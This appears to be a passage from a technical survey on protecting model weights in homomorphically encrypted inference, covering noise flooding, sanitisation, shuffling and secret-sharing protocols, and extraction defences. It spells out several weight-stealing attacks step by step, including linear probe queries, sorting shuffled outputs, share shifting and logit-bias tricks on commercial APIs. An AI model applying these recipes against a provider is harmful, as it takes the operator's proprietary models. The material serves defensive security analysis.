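*Error-Simulatable Sanitization for TFHE and Applications* (Smart and Walter, 2025) shows that this version also gives TFHE FuncCPA security, with almost no overhead. FuncCPA security covers clients that re-encrypt values they have decrypted. *Practical TFHE Ciphertext Sanitization for Oblivious Circuit Evaluation* (Hwang, 2025) leaves the bootstrapping unchanged and adds a light randomisation step at its input and another at its output.

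Sanitising takes about a second per number, so whether it is practical depends on how many numbers the server returns. For a classifier with ten classes, it takes about ten seconds on one processor thread. For a language model that returns a score for each of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama-2's vocabulary, it takes about nine hours per generated token. If the server instead picks the token under encryption, it can return the token's number as four pieces of four bits each, which take about four seconds to sanitise. The client also learns much less from a single token than from 32,000 scores, even if the noise is perfectly hidden.

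### What counts as the output in CKKS

Kluczniak's definition assumes that the output is an exact message. In CKKS, the client decrypts a number that contains the model's answer, the errors from approximating softmax and other functions with polynomials, and the noise from encryption and bootstrapping. All three depend on the weights, so the operator has to decide which of them the client may see.

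The strictest choice is to let the returned ciphertext reveal only the original network's answer. The server would then have to add enough flooding noise to hide the polynomial errors too. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, which describes a system called Themis, starts from a maximum error of 2⁻¹² for each approximated function. Hiding that error at 40 bits would take noise of at least 2²⁸, but the values lie between −1 and 1, so the noise would destroy the answer.

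A more realistic choice is to define the function as the network with its polynomial approximations. The approximation errors then count as part of the output, which the client is allowed to learn. They reveal something about how the operator built the encrypted model, since the polynomials depend on the range of values inside it. The server still has to hide the noise from encryption and bootstrapping by flooding it.

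That noise has to stay below about 2⁻⁶⁴ for the operator to return scores accurate to 2⁻⁸ with 40-bit security at N = 65,536. In the CKKS example used throughout, each bootstrapping has an average error of about 2⁻¹², and a 58-bit scale can't represent 2⁻⁶⁴. The operator would need much larger moduli and far more precise bootstrapping.

An operator could formally avoid the problem by counting the bootstrapping error as part of the output, but the definition would then permit the leak it should exclude. That error varies with the random numbers in the ciphertext, so the function would no longer depend only on the prompt and the weights.

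Even with enough flooding, a problem arises when the client shares its results and therefore adds its own noise. Suppose the network's result is 0.7312, the server adds 0.0004 and the client adds −0.0021. The official output is 0.7295, but the client can subtract its own noise to get 0.7316, which is about four times closer to the network's result. Hwang, Hwang and colleagues show in *(In)security of CKKS-based Approximate Protocols* that such protocols fail the standard simulation-based definition, because a simulator given only the official output can't produce the client's noise to match it.

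Their remedy is to generate the noise jointly. The client holds r₁ and the server holds r₂, each of which looks uniformly random by itself. Only the sum r₁ + r₂ is the small noise, so the client cannot remove the noise by subtracting r₁.

Hwang and colleagues also prove that the existing protocols meet a weaker definition, *liberal security*, in which the simulator also receives the exact result. This definition allows the client to learn every digit of each score. *Provably Secure Approximate Computation Protocols from CKKS* (2025) finds that the standard definition is easy to meet when only one party has a private input, so the difficulty arises only when the weights are secret too. A client that does not share its answers avoids this particular problem and does not need to add noise of its own.

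For a language model, converting the result to TFHE, which is an exact scheme, avoids most of these difficulties. The server picks the token under encryption and sanitises the ciphertext of its number in TFHE. CKKS errors then matter only when they change which token is picked, which is most likely when the top two scores are nearly equal. However, the server must run an encrypted comparison over the whole vocabulary for every token.

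### Clients that send malformed keys or ciphertexts

So far the client has followed the protocol, but a malicious client can choose its ciphertexts to defeat the flooding. In the toy scheme, it encrypts two zeros, so the correct answer is zero whatever the weights are. It puts a noise of 15 into the first ciphertext instead of 2. A weight of 3 turns this noise into 45, while a weight of 0 removes it. With a flood between −40 and 40, the client can tell these two weights apart for 45 of the 81 possible flood values.

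CKKS clients can also send values outside the range for which the operator fitted its polynomials. Suppose the network applies tanh, which levels off at 1 and −1, and the operator approximates it near zero by v − v³/3. If a client encrypts 100 and the network multiplies it by a secret weight of 0.3, the exact function would return tanh(30), which is 1 to more than twenty decimal places and reveals little more than the sign of the weight. The polynomial returns 30 − 9,000 = −8,970, and if the modulus is large enough to hold this number, the client can solve for the weight.

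The server can't decrypt the evaluation keys, so a client could also supply a shift key that changes the numbers instead of moving them. The server would then evaluate a different network from the one the operator meant to offer, without detecting the change.

The usual defence is a zero-knowledge proof that the keys and ciphertexts are well formed. Kluczniak writes that such proofs would extend his method to malicious clients, but that efficient ones are still being researched. Hwang designed a concrete proof for TFHE public keys and believes it is the first. Ballandras and colleagues designed a proof system for ciphertexts, ZHEnith, in which the client attaches one proof to its encrypted input and the server checks it without further messages.

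ZHEnith needs a public reference string that several parties generate together, so that nobody holds a backdoor. Its proofs rely on pairings on elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break. A client with one could forge a proof, but old proofs would still reveal nothing about the client's input. The company's preview of the system gives no timings.

In CKKS, the size of the keys is the main obstacle. The 180-bit special modulus in the example requires splitting a ciphertext into nine digits, so each shift key contains nine ciphertexts of 28 megabytes, or about 250 megabytes. A design with 50 shift distances needs more than 12 gigabytes of keys, and the proof has to cover all of them. The client proves this only once for each set of keys, which favours keeping the same keys for a long time. Changing keys for every conversation protects the client against a malicious server, but the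 client then has to repeat the proof each time.

Once the server has checked TFHE keys, it can handle bad ciphertexts by itself by bootstrapping every input first. This replaces any ciphertext with a valid one whose noise is within the known bound. CKKS bootstrapping doesn't help in the same way, because it works only for values in a limited range.

In *Maliciously Circuit-Private FHE from Information-Theoretic Principles*, Döttling and Dujmovic build homomorphic encryption that hides the computation even from a client with malformed keys, using an existing scheme as a black box. Theoretical constructions like this show that protection against malicious clients is possible, but nobody seems to have run a neural network with one.

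An operator whose only clients are a few hospitals under contract may reasonably assume that they use the official software. An operator that opens its service to anyone with a credit card can't assume this, and without proofs its flooding protects the weights only from clients that make little effort to extract them.

### Which systems include it

Few systems for encrypted inference try to hide the weights in the returned ciphertext. *EI-DDLGN* (2026), which runs networks of logic gates under TFHE, assumes that the server knows the model but leaves model confidentiality out of scope. Sanitisation would take little computation there, since only the output bits need it. *FHEON* considers a server with proprietary weights, but its privacy guarantee covers only the client's data.

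Themis treats the weights as public, so a client could download the model. It takes 366 seconds on a data-centre graphics card to process 128 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model, and an ordinary laptop can run the same model much faster unencrypted. Kluczniak argues that saving bandwidth is not a good reason for encrypted inference either, because the keys and ciphertexts a client has to send can be ten times larger than a deep neural network. The remaining reasons to use encrypted inference are that the client has too little computing power to run the model or that the operator wants to hide the weights, which requires circuit privacy.

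The survey by Al Badawi and colleagues does not count the systems with circuit privacy. Of the systems from the second section that claim to protect the weights, EncFormer has a proof, but its client has to take part throughout the computation. There seems to be no language model that runs entirely on the server under encryption and has a proof that its returned ciphertext is circuit private.

Measurements of the leak are almost as scarce. The clearest recent one is for hybrid systems, in which the client computes part of the network. In *Shuffling is Not Enough*, Kim and Lee (2026) recover an exact summary of a layer with d inputs from d + 1 queries. For fully encrypted language models, nobody seems to have measured how much of a real model's weights a client can recover from the noise. The lack of published attacks isn't evidence that an operator's weights are safe, since the toy attack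 needs only linear algebra and researchers have had little reason to attack systems that don't claim to hide their weights.

An operator checking its own design should know what noise bound the flooding relies on, how many answers per client the security level allows, and whether any operation that uses the weights comes after the flooding. It should also keep control of the server, because circuit privacy does not protect the weights from the colluding host that Sperling and Kulkarni describe.

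## Protecting the weights when the client computes part of the network

Flooding and sanitising protect the final encrypted answer, but many systems return much more. In a *hybrid* system, the server evaluates the linear layers under encryption and the client helps with the nonlinear functions between them, so the client receives data after every layer. How much this reveals about the weights depends on whether the client sees the intermediate values themselves or only randomly masked versions.

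### Why the client takes part

In *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Biswas, Chartier and colleagues (2025) found that bootstrapping took 63% to 82% of the total time in Orion, a system that runs image classifiers entirely in CKKS. Their own system, Safhire, has the client compute the activation functions. For each layer, the client encrypts the input, and the server applies its weights and returns the encrypted result. The client decrypts it and applies the exact activation function (ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero), so the server needs no polynomial approximations. The client then encrypts the outcome for the next layer with fresh noise, which removes the need for bootstrapping.

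Safhire classified a small image with ResNet-20, a network of 270,000 weights, in 131 seconds on one processor thread and a slow connection, while Orion took 867 seconds. Safhire's version of the network uses low-precision integers and was slightly less accurate, at 89.6% against 91.7%. The client also has to stay online throughout and exchange up to 170 megabytes with the server.

Safhire protects the client's input only from a server that follows the protocol. A malicious server would have more opportunities to attack than in an ordinary encrypted service, because after every layer the client re-encrypts a function of whatever it has just decrypted. FuncCPA security covers this situation.

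Showing the client the intermediate values does no harm when the weights are public. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in the same way to adapt an open model, Llama-3.2-1B, to a client's private data. The server holds only the public weights, and the client keeps a small set of private adjustments, whose effect it adds after decrypting.

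### Solving for a layer

If the weights are secret, clear intermediate values give them away almost immediately. A linear layer with d inputs computes Wx + b, where W is the weight matrix and b a list of constants called the *bias*. Suppose a layer has two inputs and three outputs. The client sends the input (0, 0) and two inputs with a single 1:

| Input | Decrypted output | Output minus bias |
|---|---|---|
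| (0, 0) | (1, 4, 0) | |
| (1, 0) | (4, 4, −2) | (3, 0, −2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 6, 5) | (−1, 2, 5) |

The first output is the bias, and the last column of the table contains the complete weight matrix, with one column of W in each row. The attack takes d + 1 queries for a layer with d inputs. It works on layers at any depth because the client supplies the input to every layer. The server receives only ciphertexts, so it can't check whether the client sent the true activations or a list of zeros with a single 1.

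A client that sends only true activations can also solve for a layer's weights, since any d + 1 sufficiently different input vectors of length d give enough equations. In a language model, each token provides one input vector. For a layer with input vectors of length 4,096, as in Llama-2-7B, the client needs about 4,097 tokens, which one long document can supply. Homomorphic encryption's noise doesn't prevent this, because the client's software has to remove it to get the right answer.

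### Shuffling the outputs

Biswas and colleagues describe the attack with single 1s in their paper on Safhire, which defends against it by shuffling each layer's outputs into a secret order before returning them to the client. ReLU acts on each number separately, so the client can apply it without knowing the order, and the server restores the order before the next layer. A client can still recover the values in the first layer's matrix, but they say it learns only a histogram of the weights in later layers. They argue that guessing the order is infeasible, since 512 outputs have 512! possible arrangements, and that no known attack could use weights in an unknown order.

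Kim and Lee's attack sorts the shuffled outputs instead of guessing their order. In the example above, suppose the server shuffles the output for (0, 1) and the client decrypts 5.2, −0.3 and 6.1. The correct outputs are whole numbers and the noise is less than 0.5, so the client rounds to 5, 0 and 6, then sorts them to get 0, 5 and 6. The sorted list is the same for every shuffle. Kim and Lee prove that d + 1 such queries recover the sorted entries of the bias and, for each column of W, the sorted entries of that column plus the bias. If the layer has no bias, the client gets the exact weights in each column, but not their order. They also prove that no attack can do this with fewer than d queries.

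In later layers, the server's unshuffling moves the client's 1 to an unknown position, so the client can't choose which column it probes. If the server keeps the same order, d queries still cover every column once. Under Safhire's design, the server draws a new order for every request, so the client has to keep probing at random until it has hit every column. For the widest layer of ResNet-20, with 576 inputs, about 5,400 queries give a 95% chance of success. Each run takes 131 seconds and can probe every layer, so 5,400 runs take about eight days.

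Kim and Lee ran the attack on TFHE ciphertexts from Concrete and recovered the sorted columns of all 21 layers of a ResNet-20 without error. With the order fixed, this took 5,712 queries in total. In simulations, the attack also worked on every layer of eight larger image networks and one image transformer.

The sorted columns identify the model, though they are not a working copy of it. Kim and Lee trained 20 networks that differed only in their random starting point, and could tell them all apart from the first layer alone. They also correctly matched 15 fine-tuned networks to their parent networks. A client could use the same method to discover that a supposedly proprietary model is a fine-tuned copy of a public one, which would make the rest of the weights much easier to find.

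The evidence that the leak also helps copy a model's behaviour is weaker. An imitation trained on the model's answers to 5,000 queries reached 71.6% accuracy, and adding summary statistics of the leaked columns raised this to 74.7%. But statistics from an unrelated network gave 74.0%, so most of the gain did not come from the secret weights.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, went further and extracted weights that work. They attacked protocols for language models that show the client shuffled activations, with a new order for each query. Suppose two nearly identical inputs give the shuffled outputs

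(0.70, 4.00, −1.20) and (−1.22, 0.69, 4.01).

The client can use a standard matching algorithm to pair the closest numbers in the two lists, hundreds at once, and reorder the second list to match the first. Prompts consist of whole tokens, so the client can't make tiny changes to them, but a rounding step in these protocols introduces small random errors that serve the same purpose. Once many outputs are in the same order, the client again has ordinary linear equations and can solve them for the weights.

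The recovered matrices have their rows and columns in the wrong order, but a network computes the same function whatever order its units are in, as long as each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move with it. The 512! possible orders therefore give no protection. On GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, two small language models, the attack cost about one dollar in queries, and the recovered weights differed from the originals by between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². Safhire was not among the targets, and its whole-number outputs may contain ties that make matching harder.

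### Why differential privacy doesn't help

Safhire's designers also appeal to *differential privacy*. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs x and x′ and any set S of results,

Pr[M(x) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) in S] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, an observer can hardly tell which input produced the result. In the *shuffle model*, many people each add noise to their own data, and a trusted party then shuffles the answers. If each person's noise provides some privacy alone, shuffling n answers strengthens it by a factor of roughly √n. Safhire uses encryption noise in place of each person's noise, and a secret order in place of the trusted party's shuffle.

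Kim and Lee object that this definition compares two inputs to the same model, whereas an operator wants the client to be unable to distinguish two *models* given the same inputs. Neither guarantee implies the other.

The noise is also too small to provide any privacy that the shuffle could strengthen. If the correct output is 4, noise of less than half a step gives a result between 3.5 and 4.5, and if it is 5, the result is between 4.5 and 5.5. These ranges don't overlap. If S is the lower range, the probability on the left of the formula is 1 and the one on the right is 0, so δ has to be at least 1, and a guarantee with δ = 1 allows any leak.

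Biswas and colleagues measured the noise in one layer and found that it stays within the limits for correct decryption, so the privacy argument doesn't require a loss of accuracy. Kim and Lee proved that the argument fails when the noise stays within those limits. The current version of the Safhire paper states the theorem only for outputs that already satisfy differential privacy, and doesn't claim to prove that they do. It also describes a second mode in which the server adds much larger noise, which makes the answers less accurate.

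Kim and Lee tested that option on ResNet-20 by adding noise after every layer. The table gives the noise as a multiple of the largest amount that still allows exact decryption.

| Noise | Networks identified | Predictions unchanged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 20 of 20 | 98.3% | 82.2% |
| 1,000× | 1 of 20 | 63.7% | 59.0% |
| 5,000× | 1 of 20 | 10.6% | 10.1% |

The network tolerates noise well beyond the exact range, but noise large enough to stop the identification also ruins the predictions. On a larger network, none of the nine noise levels tested stopped the attack while keeping the network useful. Repeating each query and averaging the results also weakens the defence. At 1,000× noise, five repetitions cut the average error in the recovered columns from 0.92 to 0.38.

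Requiring the client to prove that its ciphertexts are well formed, as in the previous section, would not be enough, because a list of zeros with a single 1 is a valid message. The client would have to prove that each new input is the ReLU of the output it last decrypted. This would stop the client from choosing inputs freely, but it could still collect equations in the weights from true activations.

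### Secret-shared values

The server can instead hide the intermediate values from the client with *secret sharing*, in which two parties hold random-looking numbers that add up to the real one. After computing an encryption of Wx + b, the server subtracts a random mask r and returns the ciphertext. In the example above, with arithmetic modulo 1000, suppose the output is (4, 4, −2) and r = (731, 208, 455). The client decrypts (273, 796, 543), and the server keeps r. The two lists add up to the output, but the client's list alone is uniformly random and contains no information about W. The mask hides only the message, and the ciphertext's noise can still leak information about the weights, so the linear step also needs circuit privacy.

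For the next linear layer, the client encrypts its share and the server adds its own under encryption. The nonlinear function in between needs multi-party computation. Additions are easy, because each party adds its own shares. To multiply two shared values x and y, the parties use shares of random numbers u, v and w = u·v prepared in advance. They reveal x − u and y − v to each other, which look random because u and v are random. Writing these differences as α and β, they compute shares of

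w + α·v + β·u + α·β,

which equals x·y. Softmax needs many such multiplications and comparisons, and nearly every step requires another exchange of messages.

GAZELLE (2018) and Cheetah (2022) used this combination for image networks. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods for hosted models, Iron adapted it to transformer operations, and BumbleBee later ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model between two parties. Other protocols add a third party that must not collude with the others. PUMA, one of these, was the first to run a model of that size and took about five minutes per token.

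| What the client sees after each layer | What it can learn about the weights | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Clear values | the whole layer | one round trip per layer |
| Shuffled values | each column's sorted values, or in some protocols a working copy | one round trip per layer |
| Random shares | nothing from the shares, if it follows the protocol | dozens of rounds per nonlinear layer |

Li and colleagues cite estimates that the nonlinear layers take 75% to 90% of the time in secret-shared protocols, and report that revealing shuffled activations makes inference tens of times faster. This speedup explains why designers keep trying to make shuffling safe.

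Combining secret sharing with homomorphic encryption can still be faster than running the whole network under encryption. *EncFormer* uses secret sharing for softmax, normalisation and activation functions, alongside CKKS without bootstrapping. On BERT-base, it was about 2 to 3.5 times as fast as two systems that use homomorphic encryption alone, on the same underlying software. Its advantage over earlier hybrids was largest against BOLT, which needed about 30 times as much communication while answering a query.

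Such ratios are hard to compare across papers. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) examined 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and found only one pair whose published results were directly comparable. Most of the systems assume two semi-honest parties and run models about the size of BERT. The largest model has 13 billion parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Das et al. project that each token would take minutes to hours, with gigabytes of data traffic and a one-time setup of terabytes.

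### Clients that alter their shares

Random shares protect the weights from a client that follows the protocol. But a malicious client can change its share, which changes the real value by the same amount, and the server can't detect this because its own share is random.

For example, one unit in the last hidden layer of a network might have the value −4 before ReLU and a weight of 3 in the final answer. ReLU turns −4 into 0, so the unit normally has no effect. If the client adds 100 to its share, the value becomes 96 and the unit adds 288 to the answer. If the client adds 101 in a second run, the unit adds 291. The difference is 3, the secret weight. Large shifts in the other units make every ReLU pass its input through unchanged, so the network becomes linear. Once the client knows the last layer, it can work backwards through the others.

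Lehmkuhl and colleagues, who designed the protocol MUSE, showed that malicious clients can extract the whole model from secure-inference protocols built for semi-honest parties, as Chandran, Gupta and colleagues (2021) recount. Extraction can still take many queries. SEEK, an attack described by Kim and Lee that also shifts intermediate values, took about 500 million queries to recover the 11.7 million weights of a ResNet-18, with a relative error of about 0.03%. At one query per second, that would take almost 16 years, so limiting queries gives an operator some protection even with a semi-honest protocol, though less as protocols get faster.

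MUSE and SIMC, a later system by Chandran and colleagues, protect the weights against malicious clients while still assuming a semi-honest server. Both use *authenticated* shares. The server picks a secret number k, and for every value v the two parties hold shares of both v and a tag k·v. The ReLU step checks that the client's inputs match their tags, so a client that adds 100 to its share of v must also add 100·k to its share of the tag. The client doesn't know k, and with a prime modulus of about 40 bits, a guess succeeds about once in a trillion tries.

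These protocols need a preparation phase before the query and several rounds of communication for each nonlinear layer, according to the comparison by Biswas and colleagues. The tags don't restrict the client's queries, so the client can still try to copy the model from the final answers.

Protocols for transformers have been slower to add this protection. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025), whose system Mosformer works with three parties, write that most existing protocols assume semi-honest parties because checking complex nonlinear functions takes so much extra computation. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the communication that nonlinear functions need when there are more than two parties. This communication grows with the square of the number of parties in earlier maliciously secure systems, but only linearly in SMASH. SMASH ran up to 18.9 times faster than earlier frameworks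 and used up to 103 times less communication.

Those ratios don't measure the overhead of malicious security, since they don't compare SMASH with a semi-honest protocol for the same model. SMASH also spreads the computation among several parties, so a service with one client and one server would need a different protocol.

### When the client works with the host

If the operator rents its server, the client can also collude with the host. The host returns the encrypted weights in place of the answer, and the operator unknowingly helps to decrypt them. Sperling and Kulkarni call this the *Silver Platter* attack (see the second section). Tags on the client's shares would not prevent it, because the host does the cheating.

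Their remedy, SONNI, hides the operator's test values among the client's data. The operator also shuffles the positions, and the function for the test values has the same form as the model, so the host can't tell data from tests. The operator and the client then check the result before the client can read anything:

1. The operator multiplies every position of the result by a secret random number and supplies its share of the decryption. The client now sees only scrambled numbers.
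2. The operator tells the client which positions hold test results. The client rounds them, to remove CKKS errors, and sends back a hash (a short fingerprint of the numbers).
3. If the hash matches the operator's own calculation, the operator reveals the random numbers and the client recovers its answer.

A host that steals k weights has to put them in k positions, and it goes undetected only if none of these is a test position. With m test positions out of 1,024, the chance of this is at most about (1 − m/1024)ᵏ. The probability quoted earlier, 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸, is the chance of stealing all 32,768 weights one at a time when m = 2. Smaller thefts are much more likely to succeed. By the same formula, with m still 2, the host has an even chance of taking about 355 weights before the first failed check. With 512 test positions, the chance of stealing even 10 weights falls below one in a thousand,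 but the tests then take up half of every ciphertext.

The hash may also leak the client's answer to a dishonest operator, which could name the positions of the answer instead of those of the tests. Sperling and Kulkarni rely on the hash to keep the values secret, but a hash hides a value only if the value is hard to guess. If the answer is one of a few rounded scores, the operator can multiply each possibility by its own random numbers, hash the results, and look for a match. Random numbers that only the client knew would prevent this, but then the operator could not compute the expected hash by itself.

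The calculated odds assume that the operator stops after the first failed check. The operator can't tell from a failure whether the client was involved, since a faulty or malicious host can cause the same mismatch alone. Allowing the client to retry gives a thief another chance each time, but never allowing it could lose the operator an honest hospital because of a problem with its own host.

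## Limiting what the answers reveal

Even if the operator hides the noise in the returned ciphertext and shows the client no intermediate values, the client still receives the answer f_W(x) for any x it chooses. Encryption cannot stop the client from learning about the weights W from these answers, because a trusted third party running the model would return the same ones.

In an example from *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), a hospital sends four encrypted biomarker values to a laboratory. The laboratory's secret model multiplies each value by a weight, adds a constant and returns an encrypted risk score. The hospital then sends one input of all zeros and four inputs with a single 1, the same kind of queries that recover a single layer in a hybrid system. These five queries recovered the model to within 1.2 × 10⁻¹³, the precision of CKKS. The laboratory could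 convert the score to a probability p with a logistic function, but a client that sees p in full can recover the score by computing ln(p/(1 − p)).

### Weights, behaviour and training data

A client may want the model's weights, a copy that behaves like the model, or information about the training records. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) also covers attacks that steal prompts, such as an operator's hidden instructions to its model.

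Attackers have recovered all the weights from final answers only for fairly small networks. Kim and Lee cite an attack that took between 370,000 and 3 million queries on networks with 4,000 to 100,000 parameters. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that such methods don't scale to commercial language models because they need tiny changes to the input, which prompts don't allow, and can't handle attention and several other components. Commercial models are also far larger than the networks these attacks have recovered.

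A copied model's *accuracy* is how well it does the task, and its *fidelity* is how often it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included. A competitor usually needs only accuracy, which it can get without learning any of the original's weights.

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) defines extraction of training data as getting the model to generate text from a set that the operator wants to protect. *Membership inference* is a weaker attack that only guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. Anyone who holds the weights can compute the answers, so querying a model never reveals more than holding it would. An operator can therefore run the best known membership attacks on its own unencrypted model before launch. *HE-OFT* reports such a test on the classifier that its protocol keeps encrypted. The attack scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on that classifier, where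 0.5 is a random guess, and 0.69 on a complete image model of the kind that other protocols release.

A better attack might still succeed, whereas differential privacy limits the advantage of any attacker to e^ε − 1. This bound is useful only when ε is below about 0.69. *HE-OFT* compares it with the accuracy of FedAUXfdp, a method for joint training with differential privacy. FedAUXfdp lost 0.6 percentage points of accuracy at ε = 1, where the bound is useless, and 41 points at ε = 0.1, where the bound is about 10%.

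### How scores expose the last layer

In its last step, a language model multiplies its hidden state, a list of h numbers, by a matrix L with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives a score for each token. The number h, called the model's *width*, is much smaller than the vocabulary.

Take a vocabulary of four tokens, a width of 2, and a secret L with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). The client sends three prompts:

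| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| 3 | (5, 5) | (5, 5, 10, 5) |

The third list of scores is the first plus twice the second. Every later list is also a combination of the first two, because all of them come from hidden states with two numbers. The client concludes that the width is 2.

The client also learns the last layer, L, apart from a choice of coordinates. Writing the first two score lists side by side as columns gives the matrix L·G, where the columns of G are the two hidden states. A model with L·G as its last layer and correspondingly transformed hidden states would give exactly the same scores, so no client can tell from the scores whether the operator uses L or L·G.

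In real models, rounding errors prevent any list from being an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore use the singular value decomposition, which measures how much a collection of lists varies in each independent direction. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the number of directions with sizeable variation grew with every query and stopped at 2,048. The method found the width to within one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

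In 2024, commercial services did not return complete score lists, but some returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could add a large bias to any token so that the service returned its log-probability, then subtract the bias. For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, which have widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

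The same paper uses an interface that returns every score only as a teaching example, because the team knew of no commercial service that offered one. The usual design for encrypted inference does return every score. Llama-2-7B has a width of 4,096, and the client gets one full list of scores for each generated token, so it needs slightly more than 4,096 tokens for the attack. At the 33 seconds per token that Park and colleagues reported, that takes about 38 hours. CKKS errors would blur the point at which the values drop, so the client might need extra tokens.

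The last layer holds only about 2% of Llama-2-7B's weights, which isn't enough to run the model. But full scores also help an attacker copy the rest of the model's behaviour. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) reports a 2025 proof by Golowich and others that an attacker who sees the complete probabilities can copy a model in polynomial time if its scores vary in few directions. This may still be slow in practice.

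Commercial services typically return at most 20 probabilities per token, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability*. This limit hides less than it seems to, because a user can still work out the total probability of the hidden tokens. If the 20 visible probabilities add up to 0.99, the hidden tokens share the remaining 0.01.

### Training a copy on the answers

Most copying in practice doesn't involve scores. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on text that a stronger model writes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. A limit on each account would not have stopped them unless Anthropic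 also checked who was opening accounts.

Some providers return a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text to make distillation harder. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that very simple attacks get around this by reconstructing approximate reasoning. It also argues that tests of such defences are misleading, because a capable copier would follow distillation with reinforcement learning, and models trained both ways perform best. Summaries are also hard to provide in encrypted inference. If the client decrypts each token to continue the answer, it sees all the reasoning. To hide the reasoning, the server has to generate the whole text under encryption and then run the model again to write the summary.

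For now, encrypted services are slow enough to make copying their models impractical. At 33 seconds per token, one of Park and colleagues' eight-card machines, handling one query at a time, would need about 4,200 years to produce 16 million answers of 250 tokens. If the operator offered an unencrypted interface to the same model, a copier would use that instead, unless they wanted to hide their prompts from the operator's detection systems.

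### Which defences survive

| Defence | What the server must know | Works under encryption? |
|---|---|---|
| Query limits and pricing | number of ciphertexts | yes |
| Identity, payment and network checks | account data | yes |
| Altering the model before launch | nothing about the query | yes |
| Noise or less detail in answers | nothing about the query | yes, with extra computation |
| Screening prompts or answers | their content | only with an encrypted classifier |
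| Spotting unusual query patterns | the content of many prompts | no |
| Recognising a repeated prompt | whether two prompts match | no |

Encryption stops the provider from detecting patterns across prompts, which is a serious loss. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that each query in an extraction attack looks plausible, and the evidence builds up only over many requests. Anthropic likewise describes prompts that seem harmless individually but arrive in tens of thousands of variations. However, it traced the three campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and other technical signs, and it saw accounts with shared payment methods and synchronised timing. An encrypted service still has this kind of information unless clients connect through an anonymous channel.

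*HE-OFT* adds several defences that need to read the query: giving misleading answers to unusual inputs, demanding more computation from suspicious clients, and marking answers with a hidden pattern that depends on the query. *Fusion* (2022) had already made a similar point about secure inference in general, and recommended changing the model's final step before the service opens so that it slightly distorts the probabilities. This makes every answer somewhat less accurate, including those for honest clients.

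How many queries to allow depends on what each answer contains. In HE-OFT, the client runs a public model on its own text and encrypts the resulting 768 numbers, and the server applies a secret last layer. A client that receives scores recovers that layer from 769 answers. If it receives only the chosen category, a copy that agrees with the original on 90% of inputs takes about 12,000 answers for four categories and 200,000 for 77. The measurements roughly fit

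number of queries ≈ 0.4 · C · d / ε,

where C is the number of categories, d is the number of inputs to the layer, and ε is the share of answers on which the copy may differ. For C = 4, d = 768 and ε = 0.1, this gives 12,288.

The operator should set its limit well below this number, because the test attack was simple and published attacks need far fewer queries to make very accurate copies. Clients can also pool their answers, so if nine might collude, each can have only about 1,300. If a rented host does the counting, it may not enforce the limit, so *HE-OFT* suggests a separate service that the parties trust only to count.

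### Sending less in each answer

The most useful restriction is to return the chosen token instead of the scores, which requires the server to find the largest of thousands of encrypted scores. Comparing them in pairs is slow in CKKS because each comparison needs a high-degree polynomial and usually a bootstrapping step.

CutMax, the method in *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*, avoids comparisons by repeatedly widening the gap between the largest score and the rest. In each round, the server subtracts the mean, divides by a multiple of the standard deviation, adds 1, and raises every number to a power. For example, if the scores are 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the server divides by the standard deviation itself and uses a power of 3, the first round gives about 15.8, 2.2, 0.001 and 0.001. The largest number is then 88% of the total, and 98% after a second round. Finally,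 the server divides every number by the total, which gives a value close to 1 for the chosen token and close to 0 for the others.

With four rounds and higher powers, CutMax took 3.4 seconds for a vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens and 4.6 seconds for one of 152,000 on a single data-centre graphics card. It picked the right token for all 100 prompts tested with each vocabulary. This would add roughly a tenth to Park and colleagues' 33 seconds per token, though the hardware differed. HE-OFT uses pairwise comparisons under a key that several parties share. On one processor core, its queries take 443 seconds if they return one of four categories and 2.6 seconds if they return scores.

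Services often sample a token at random instead of always taking the most likely one. The server can do this by adding suitable random numbers to the encrypted scores before finding the largest. CutMax also has a version that never picks a token from the unlikely tail, which ordinary random sampling did in 9.3% of draws. But sampling reveals more than always choosing the top token, because a client can ask the same question 10,000 times, count the results and estimate each token's probability to within about half a percentage point.

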